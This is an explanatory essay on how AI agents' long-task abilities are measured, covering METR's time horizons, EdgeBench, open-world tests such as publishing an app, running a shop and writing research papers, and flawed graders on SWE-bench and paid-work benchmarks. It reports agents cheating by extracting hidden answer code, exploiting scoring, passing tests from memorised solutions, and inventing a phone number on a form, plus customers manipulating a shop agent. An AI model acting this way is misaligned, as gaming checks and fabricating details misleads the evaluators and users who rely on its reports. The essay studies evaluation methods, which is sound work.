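A failure rate that seems to decline doesn't prove that agents become more reliable during a task. The curves use only the final result of each run, so they compare tasks of different lengths and don't follow an agent through any one task. Suppose that an agent fails at a constant rate during every task, but has a half-life of 16 hours on familiar tasks and one hour on unfamiliar ones. If half the tasks of every length are familiar, its overall 50% horizon is about three hours. With a constant failure rate and a three-hour half-life on all tasks, it would succeed on about 2.5% of 16-hour tasks, but it actually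 succeeds on 25%, almost all of them familiar.

METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help with the tasks that have mixed results but not with those the agent always fails.

### The latest horizons and their limits

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, as Time Horizon 1.1, and measured 14 models on it. The 50% horizons of five of them, in minutes with 95% confidence intervals, were:

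| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

On the new tasks, GPT-4 looked weaker and the newer models looked stronger, so progress looked faster even though the models were the same. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (129–211) to 131 days (107–161). For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, a figure which still uses the old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

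Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises all the horizons together. If every horizon were double its true value, the date at which agents reach a longer horizon would move by only one doubling, or about seven months on the long-run trend. This is one of the better arguments for the method, but it doesn't cover errors in the doubling time, which changed when the tasks changed. Such an error would move a long-range forecast much further, including their central estimate of mid-2029 for a horizon of one working month (167 hours).

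In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January figures predate this correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. That number is less exact than it looks, because there is little data near the top of the range:

- Without the tasks that are publicly available, the horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced most of the difference to a handful of machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.
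- If METR pretends that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon drops to about nine hours. A more capable model would thus get a shorter horizon. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches further to the right, where there are few results to hold it down.
- Human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest labels are therefore likely to be overestimates. A rough correction gives 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR puts little weight on the exact figure.

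METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of them. Critics have made similar complaints about the original suite. *How to game the METR plot* points out that just 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were advancing. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. METR has acknowledged some of these limitations, and its wide confidence intervals reflect the small number of tasks, but not bias in the choice of tasks or people.

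Adding long tasks takes a lot of human time. Timing two people on each of 40 tasks that take 100 hours would require 8,000 hours, about four years of full-time work for one person. Kwa and colleagues used 2,529 hours of human attempts in total. In a progress report, METR (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

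GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June, cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (5–40). Discarding them gives 71 hours (13–11,400), because that leaves no data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR regards none of these values as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

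High reliability is hard to measure even for shorter tasks. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon does not mean that people can delegate every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The share of tasks with faulty grading would have to be far below 1%, since otherwise even a perfect agent would appear to fall short of 99%.

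### Whose hours and what kind of work

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a skilled newcomer. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real issues from one of METR's software projects to both the project's maintainers and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and the AI models didn't fully resolve it in about 30 runs. Overall, the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The sample is very small, but it suggests that an eight-hour horizon may correspond to much less than a day's work for an employee who knows the project.

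Using an agent's time horizon to compare it with a person also causes difficulties. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human contractors, they measured a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though the contractors were paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on. This behaviour also affects the task lengths, which are averaged only over successful attempts and so leave out people who would have needed longer. Some long tasks may therefore be harder than their labels imply, which is the opposite of the error that noise causes.

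Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the approach to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. In some sets of tasks, the time people need may not predict a model's success at all. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer.

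Real work is often messier than a test, and Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They checked their longer tasks for 16 features that tend to make work difficult, such as mistakes that cannot be undone, an environment that changes by itself and no way to check an answer before submitting it. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to the rate expected for a task of that length. But the rate of improvement was similar for messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

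This is some evidence against the view that progress on benchmarks doesn't extend to messy work, but the tasks covered a limited range of messiness. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than eight, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have nine to 15. They also chose the features partly because they expected current models to struggle with them, so the penalty for messiness may differ for later models.

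People and models don't always find the same things messy. In one experiment, the researchers gave the files in a search task meaningless names and made the request vaguer. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact report title given in the request, found no match because the files used a different title, and then guessed. The vaguer request led it to search more widely.

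METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole and not just with an automatic grader. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, and none involves an extended exchange with a person, so it is hard to say what a horizon of months would mean for work that depends on other people. METR points out in its note that a three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace an employee who receives regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the job entirely alone, and the tests don't distinguish between the two.

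### Three meanings of "long"

A task can be long because a person needs many hours to do it, because an agent runs for a long time, or because evidence of whether an action was right arrives late (the feedback delay). A time horizon measures only how long tasks take people. An agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours, and METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

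*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed team, was designed around running time. Its 134 tasks range from optimising software and analysing scientific data to proving theorems and playing games. ByteDance gave each of five models three 12-hour attempts at every task. It extended the runs to 28 hours on 80 tasks and to 72 hours on 18, with fewer models. Recorded estimates of the time an expert would need average 57.2 hours per task, well beyond the longest task in METR's suite, although such estimates are less reliable than timed attempts.

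During a run, the agent can test its work locally and submit it to a separate grader, which checks it against hidden cases and returns a score or comments. The evaluators also grade the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the results. Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far follows a curve of the form

*S*(*t*) = *S*max/(1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β)

where *t* is now the agent's running time, *S*max is the highest score it would approach with unlimited time, and *t*mid is the time it needs to get halfway there. This is METR's logistic curve turned round, with scores rising as the agent spends more time instead of falling as the tasks get longer. When ByteDance fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the average scores up to 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point out of 100.

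The impressive regularity is in the averages, while progress on single tasks included long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and setbacks. A best-so-far score can't fall, so the curve also doesn't show any damage that an agent does to its own earlier work. Several other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with a typical error of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39, so forecasts far beyond 72 hours would again depend on the choice of curve.

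*EdgeBench* adds evidence to the dispute about chains of short tasks. Agents that built on what they had learned earlier in a run did better than agents that started afresh each time, so at least on these tasks, a long run is more than the best of several short attempts. But agents can learn this way only because the benchmark provides plenty of feedback during the run. The tasks have long running times and involve a great deal of human work, but the feedback comes quickly.

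A software company might ask an agent to rewrite a large accounting program in another programming language, with thousands of tests that the new version must pass. A programmer might need a year, and the agent might run for days, but the tests reveal most errors within minutes. The company might also ask the agent to set a pricing policy for the program. A manager could write one in an afternoon and an agent in a few minutes, but the company may have to wait a year to see whether customers renew their contracts. Even then, it may not know whether those who left did so because of the price or because a competitor released a better product.

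On METR's scale, the rewrite would take about 2,000 hours and the pricing policy about three. An agent could make thousands of mistakes during the rewrite and still succeed, because the tests would let it find and correct them. Success there would be little evidence that it could choose a good price, because it would have to get the price roughly right before seeing any results. A benchmark could include the pricing task, but its grader would have to judge the policy document, for example by comparing it with experts' recommendations. A simulated business could show the agent a year of sales within hours, but the results would depend on how the designers expected customers to behave.

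Feedback delays affect part of the rewrite as well, since passing the tests doesn't show how easy the new program will be to maintain.

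## Long tasks in open settings, judged by close reading

Evaluators can also test whether an agent can set good prices by letting it run a real shop and seeing how the business does. Anthropic tried this in its office in 2025. Other groups have had agents build a web browser from scratch, try to raise money for charity or publish an app. Kapoor and colleagues call such tests open-world evaluations. Researchers give an agent a few long, realistic tasks, usually in a live setting, and judge it mainly by reading closely what it did.

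### Where the category begins and ends

Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations on five dimensions:

- Openness: does the agent deal with live users, services or platforms, or does it work in a sealed test environment?
- Complexity and duration: would the task take a person days or weeks, with many steps that depend on each other?
- Number of tasks: are there few enough tasks for someone to inspect each attempt in detail?
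- Human intervention: may people help when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test?
- Method of assessment: does the verdict rest on a reading of the transcripts or on an average score?

SWE-bench is at the benchmark end of all five. Other cases are harder to place, because no single dimension decides the matter.

Kapoor and colleagues consider GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, very similar to an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work, although the experts look at the finished documents and not at how the agent produced them. In a common variant called GDPval-AA, a language model does the grading, and the test works much like an ordinary benchmark. But the choice of grader affects only how the work is assessed. Even with expert graders, GDPval consists of separate tasks outside any live setting, so it arguably remains closer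 to a benchmark.

The opposite case is a very long task in a sandbox, such as a video game. In February 2025, Anthropic streamed its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*. The game had no connection to real users or services, but viewers could follow every move. Claude got stuck in one part for about 80 hours, whereas most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours. Kapoor and colleagues count this as an open-world evaluation, partly because people intervened during the run, but their survey table lists the human role as setup only. The label therefore covers tests that are similar but don't all share the same features, so readers still need to know how a particular test ran.

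An open-world evaluation doesn't necessarily measure long-run or indirect effects. Many still use peer-like tasks that are just longer and messier than those in benchmarks. Building a compiler, for example, is a long job, but an employer could give it to a human programmer too.

### Publishing an app

Kapoor and his co-authors also founded CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which regularly runs open-world evaluations. In the first one, they asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the bureaucracy around it: a developer has to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy on a public web page, answer compliance questions and then deal with Apple's reviewers.

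The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for long-running tasks. It controlled a virtual Mac and had accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Kapoor and colleagues first made two dry runs, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple. They also told the agent that this was an evaluation and that avoidable requests for help would count against it, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

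In the main run, the agent needed about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

People stepped in five times. Four were due to Apple's rules, such as a block on automated clicks in security dialogs, or to a crash of OpenClaw. The fifth was avoidable. The agent could not find login details it had received earlier and asked for help. When a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored access key and carried on.

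A pass mark would have recorded a success and nothing else. By reading the transcripts and inspecting the app, Kapoor and colleagues also learned the following:

- When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one, using a number reserved for fiction. It could have asked, as it did about the login details. The warning about avoidable requests may have encouraged it to make something up.
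- Monitoring first cost $35 an hour, which would have come to about $8,400 over ten days. Without any prompting, the agent began to delegate the checks to subagents (helpers with a smaller share of its history) and to keep shorter notes. The cost fell to $3 an hour.
- The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its screenshot in the store has obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers let both through.

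The invented number matters most to anyone who wants to leave such an agent unattended. The agent asked in one case and made something up in another, which makes it less predictable than an agent that always asks or never does. Apple raised no objections, so it remains unknown whether the agent could have handled a rejection.

### Running a shop

Running a business, unlike getting an app published, has no set end, and earlier decisions determine what the owner can do later. Andon Labs tests agents by having them run businesses, both simulated and real. In its benchmark Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It orders stock, sets prices and pays running costs, and the evaluators measure how much money it ends up with. The long delays between decisions and their results pass in simulated time, so the evaluators don't have to wait for them. They can also start every model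 from the same position as often as they like.

The real counterpart is Project Vend, in which Andon Labs and Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small automated store in Anthropic's office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers who paid actual money. Kapoor and colleagues summarise three phases:

1. From June 2025, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the store for several weeks. It incurred substantial losses through poor planning, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and excessive discounts.
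2. A second phase used newer models and added more locations. It was more successful, with a reported profit every week. However, *Wall Street Journal* staff who tried to manipulate the agent got it to give its products away for free.
3. In 2026, Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Luna's task is to make a profit, which includes designing the brand, choosing the products and hiring human employees.

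Small errors can ruin a business because their effects carry over from one decision to the next. Suppose a shop starts with $1,000 and each week spends all its money on stock, then sells the stock. If it earns 3% a week, it has about $2,160 after half a year. If slightly too many discounts turn this into a 2% loss, it has about $590. After the first week, the difference is only $50, which a few unusual customers could explain, so the manager may not notice the mistake before the losses grow. False beliefs can build up in the same way. If an agent wrongly records that a delivery has arrived, it may promise the goods to customers and then offer discounts to the ones it disappoints.

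Most benchmarks reset the environment after every task, so they can't show problems that build up from an agent's earlier work. These problems occur in software projects as well as in shops. Kapoor and colleagues report that in Anthropic's C compiler experiment, the program grew to about 100,000 lines, and at that size the agents' bug fixes began to break parts that had worked.

Simulated and real businesses have complementary weaknesses as tests. In a simulation, an evaluator can change one thing, such as the model, and run the year again. The office shop's improvement is harder to interpret because the models and the number of locations changed together. But the shop's real customers looked for ways to cheat the agent that a simulation's designers might never have thought of, and they found one during the phase when the shop was making money. An average weekly profit would not have revealed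 that weakness, just as a pass mark does not reveal an invented phone number.

Luna's shop comes closer than the other tests to the long feedback delays of ordinary business. It may take three years to learn whether the shop was worth its lease, and by then the model that made the early decisions will be long out of date. The shop's results will also depend on how human employees respond to an AI manager, which no test of the model alone could measure.

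### Research without an answer key

Research is harder to score than running a shop, which has accounts, because part of the job is to decide what would count as an answer. Most tests of whether AI agents can do AI research avoid this difficulty by giving the agent a fixed number to improve, such as the time needed to train a small model. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind peer review, but acceptance depends partly on luck. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge some of that year's submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

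*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a later CRUX experiment that tried a third method, called a shadow evaluation. The researchers have an agent work on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask that paper's authors to grade the result like a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

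They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first paper's question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second paper's goal was an alarm that warns when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm has to work without access to the correct answers.

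Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw. It had $3,000 for its own use of the model, separate credits for GPU experiments, and five days, which the team later extended to six. It could ask a subagent to review its drafts, and it could also send them to three outside AI reviewing tools. Apart from the extension, people intervened only to fix a bug in OpenClaw and to request a more readable final version.

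The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. This surprised nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, who had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The papers themselves failed. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personality traits got a 2 and the one on TabPFN got a 1. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, said the agent made "a huge leap" when it tested a few signals without success and concluded that the model contained no useful signal. The graders did find some minor findings interesting, and they thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

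The transcripts show something the grades alone don't, which is that agents with good ideas and working experiments ended up with poor papers because they gave up on their best ideas very early. One agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods, but it settled on one method after five hours. The other considered six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests with artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that the task couldn't be done.

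The agents also failed to make good use of criticism. Their own reviewing subagents never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. In *EdgeBench*, where agents improved with feedback, the grader returned results that an agent could try to raise. Here, the feedback showed that the idea was weak, but not which idea would be better.

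The agents also left more than half of their model budgets unspent and forgot some of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected without review.

There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

- The harness may have held the agents back. The bug forced OpenClaw to restart the session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and each restart cost the agent some of its accumulated context. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw many of the same failures. This agent did find real data to work with. However, it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the best one properly.
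- The task required a paper. An honest researcher with no result might have preferred to submit nothing, but the agents didn't have that option.
- Nobody gave human researchers the same questions and the same six days. The original authors had months and far more computing power, so the experiment measures the agents against a published standard and not against what a person could have done in the same time.
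- The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. They are also co-authors of the evaluation. Stephan Rabanser belongs both to the team that designed it and to the authors of the original TabPFN paper.

The graders' preferences probably don't explain the outcome, since AI subagents reviewing the papers independently found many of the same faults. The subagents were milder than the graders, however, and mostly chose "weak reject". It is also unclear whether they can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

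Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect agents to speed up the kinds of AI progress that need only measurable improvements, such as making existing systems more efficient, but they doubt that this would be enough for explosive progress. The failures in the study provide little evidence either way, because it doesn't measure how much of AI development depends on open-ended research.

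The results may also date quickly. In pilot runs without extended reasoning, the same model wrote papers too poor to send to the graders, so changing one setting made a noticeable difference. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### What one success can warn of

The main argument for open-world evaluations is that they give early warning. A benchmark usually measures what an agent achieves on average with a modest budget. But if an agent can do something once, with generous funding and some help, many people may soon be able to use agents to do it cheaply and without help. App stores, companies and regulators need time to prepare, so they should want to know what agents can do at best before that level of performance becomes common.

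The app experiment is a good example of when to use pass@k, which measures whether any of several attempts works. Setting up the agent took about eight hours of work and $50, but a spammer would have to do this only once. Each further app would cost around $25 to develop and submit, plus whatever the spammer chose to spend on monitoring. A spammer with a thousand apps wouldn't mind if most of them failed. Because of this risk of spam, Kapoor and colleagues informed Apple four weeks before they published.

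The warning is about what is possible, and a forecast would need other evidence. We can't tell from one accepted app how many people want to submit spam, whether Apple would notice a thousand similar apps from the same source, or how much worse the store would become for its users. When Kapoor and colleagues wrote their paper, App Store reviews appeared to have slowed, possibly because of coding agents, but developers were still publishing far fewer apps than at the peak in 2016.

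How useful a success is as a warning also depends on exactly what the AI achieved. Anthropic's C compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but one of the first complaints from users was that it failed on "hello world", a very simple program for beginners. Enthusiasts were impressed that months of expert work had been done in days, while critics objected that nobody would use the compiler in practice. Kapoor and colleagues think both sides had a point, and recommend that experimenters say in advance which capability they are testing and what a success would imply.

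### Objections to small, open tests

The obvious objection is that the samples are small. If an agent succeeds in its only attempt, its true success rate could still be anywhere from about 5% to 100%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it fails in both of two attempts, the rate could still be as high as 78%. Kapoor and colleagues reply that large samples are needed to measure average performance, but not to show that something is possible. They also recommend reporting success rates per dollar or over many attempts where researchers can afford it.

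This reply works for successes but is weaker for failures, since a failed attempt doesn't prove that something is impossible. Close reading helps because it provides more information than a count. If both papers had narrowly missed acceptance, they would have been weak evidence of inability. But the agents abandoned every promising idea for both papers on the first day, with most of the budget unspent, which is better evidence, though only about these agents and questions of this kind.

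Small tests also can't rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ by more than two different agents do. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this.

Human help makes it harder to tell how much of a result is due to the agent. In one experiment that Kapoor and colleagues survey, researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed on their own, producing solutions that only exploited the scoring, but Claude Code succeeded with human guidance. Reporting only the success would give a very misleading picture of what the agent can do by itself. But banning help would bring back the incidental failures that make benchmark scores too low. Kapoor and colleagues propose recording when, why and how people intervened, so that readers can judge the result. They admit that their own decision to blame the crash on OpenClaw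 and not on the agent was a judgement call.

Another difficulty is that the internet changes. An agent may solve a task by finding someone else's solution online, which is weak evidence of how it would handle a new task. Next year's agents will find even more solutions there, including published accounts of earlier evaluations, so scores may improve even if the models don't. Some benchmarks with web access have the same problem. Sealing off the environment would solve it but make the test less realistic. Unpublished questions, like those in the shadow evaluations, are a partial remedy, but each one works only until the paper is published.

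Tests in open settings can also affect outsiders who never agreed to take part.

Many reports come only from the people who ran the experiment, some of whom work for the company that sells the model. Outside scrutiny can considerably change how a result is judged. An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet services company, reported that Claude had rebuilt 94% of Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, for about $1,100. Other programmers then found security problems and pointed out that much of the result depended on software and tests that people had already written.

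Independent researchers have biases too. Kapoor and Narayanan are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose that this could influence how they design experiments and interpret results. Their team includes people with other expectations, and it published the disagreements. For instance, some co-authors attribute the research agents' failures to faulty reasoning, while the core team attributes them to a lack of creativity. In future studies, they want to include "adversarial collaborators" in the core team.

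Publishing the transcripts lets others check the reading, even when they can't repeat the run. The app experiment's transcripts are public, but Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed ones for the research paper that had not yet appeared. Even a careful team may miss things in a transcript, because a single long run can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers discovered the invented phone number only after it had gone to Apple, and they now recommend having a second agent monitor the first as it works.

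## When passing the test is not doing the work

Few teams can afford to read hundreds of long transcripts for every new model, so most scores depend on a grader's verdicts. A false pass occurs when a grader accepts work that doesn't serve its purpose, and a false failure when it rejects work that does. If *p* is an agent's true success rate, *a* is the share of good work that the grader rejects and *b* is the share of bad work that it accepts, the expected score is

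score = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 20%. An agent with a true success rate of 50% also scores 50%, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. But when an agent's true success rate rises from 20% to 80%, its score rises only from 32% to 68%. A plausible average therefore doesn't prove that the grader works, and someone has to check individual verdicts to find out.

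### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

In March 2026, METR published such a check for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three software projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. In its main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the automated tests as rejected.

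The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had originally merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated scores, compared with 35 points before it. The adjustment is correct if reviewers mistakenly reject about a third of good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accept some bad patches, the adjusted rates are too high.

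Some of the patches the maintainers rejected fixed the bug but ignored the project's conventions or were hard to read. Others broke something else or didn't really fix the bug, problems the tests should have caught. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches hardly rose, but many attempts went from failing the tests to being rejected only for poor code quality.

METR also used the verdicts to calculate time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Tasks in SWE-bench cover a narrow range of lengths, so neither number is precise, but METR considers the large difference between them robust. Other suites may have better or worse graders, so we can't assume the same sixfold difference for every published horizon.

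The study's limits could bias its results in either direction. The agents couldn't revise their patches after feedback, and METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems with code quality. The newest model tested was Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised human patches that their own projects had merged. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made review easier for the agents. METR thinks the results make it slightly less surprising that developers in its early-2025 trial worked more slowly with AI.

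### Correct solutions that fail the tests

METR's maintainers looked at a few patches that the tests had rejected and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues. The sample wasn't random, and even if it had been, this result would be compatible with a true share of up to 19%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task.

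In one task, a user wants a code-diagramming program to take account of type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a function expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the human programmer happened to choose. The description never mentions this name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. The reviewers found overly strict tests like this in 35.5% of the audited tasks. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things that the description leaves out. For example, one description covers a single error in a mathematical function, but the human patch fixed three and the tests check all of them.

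OpenAI's findings are compatible with METR's. OpenAI chose the tasks that were hardest for a good model, and these are bound to include impossible ones. It found 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark if all the others are sound. This is still more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. An agent's patch can also be wrong even when the task's tests are unfair.

An agent that solved every sound task and failed every flawed one would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, but models also passed tasks that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for, so a memorised answer can pass where a correct new one would fail. The model's reasoning mentioned that parameter and roughly which version of the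 software introduced it, which suggests that release notes were in its training data. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or human fixes from memory, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's ID.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed that 200 of these were broken, and human engineers confirmed 249. In some tasks, the main flaw was that the tests checked too little, so an unfinished solution could pass. This was true of 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

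Excluding those tasks, roughly 24% of the benchmark consists of tasks that may reject a correct solution. An agent that failed all of that 24% could score at most about 76%, but the best score was 80.3%, so at least one model must have passed some of these tasks by luck, from memory or by looking up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

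OpenAI competes with the companies whose scores it questions. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring SWE-bench Verified, because a contaminated test can make rivals look better. However, the tasks are public, so anyone can check OpenAI's examples.

### Two tests of paid work

Even a fair test of a bug fix doesn't show whether anyone would pay for the fix. Two benchmarks of paid work were designed to test this more directly, and their first results were very different.

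OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine major sectors of the US economy (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). Experts compare an AI system's output with a professional's and judge which is better. The other benchmark contains 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, together with their briefs and input files (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The projects took the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and cost a median of $200. Evaluators decide whether the AI's work fulfils the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work meets this standard.

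| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 categories of freelance work |
| Success | Experts rate the output as better than a professional's, or equal to it | A reasonable client would accept the project, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Best first result | 47% (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) |
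| Later result | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) | 15.8% (Fable 5, mid-2026) |

The first GDPval result comes from a report by the news site CoinGeek, and the later one from Arora. Many comparisons since then use GDPval-AA, the variant with an AI grader. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* derives its ratings from blind comparisons between models. In June 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.8 first with a rating of 1,890. This rating shows how the model compares with other models, but it can't be converted into a success rate against professionals.

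Part of the gap between 47% and 2.5% comes from the different criteria. An output can win a comparison on GDPval and still be unusable, whereas a client who ordered a 60-second advertisement won't accept half of it, however good the animation is.

The choice of tasks probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues say many professions share GDPval's tasks, such as writing, web search and administration. They wanted their own index to represent the wider freelance market, so it includes architecture, product design, video and game development. Many of these projects require several consistent files in specialised formats. Scale Labs' results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, and technical problems such as corrupt files in 17.6%. The early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing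 and data retrieval.

METR's study gives a rough idea of how much a stricter criterion alone can lower scores. On the same patches, replacing the tests with maintainers' judgements cut the scores by about half. If applying a client's standard also cut GDPval's 47% by about half, the result would still be over 20%. This is only an analogy, and measuring the effect properly would require graders to apply both standards to the same work.

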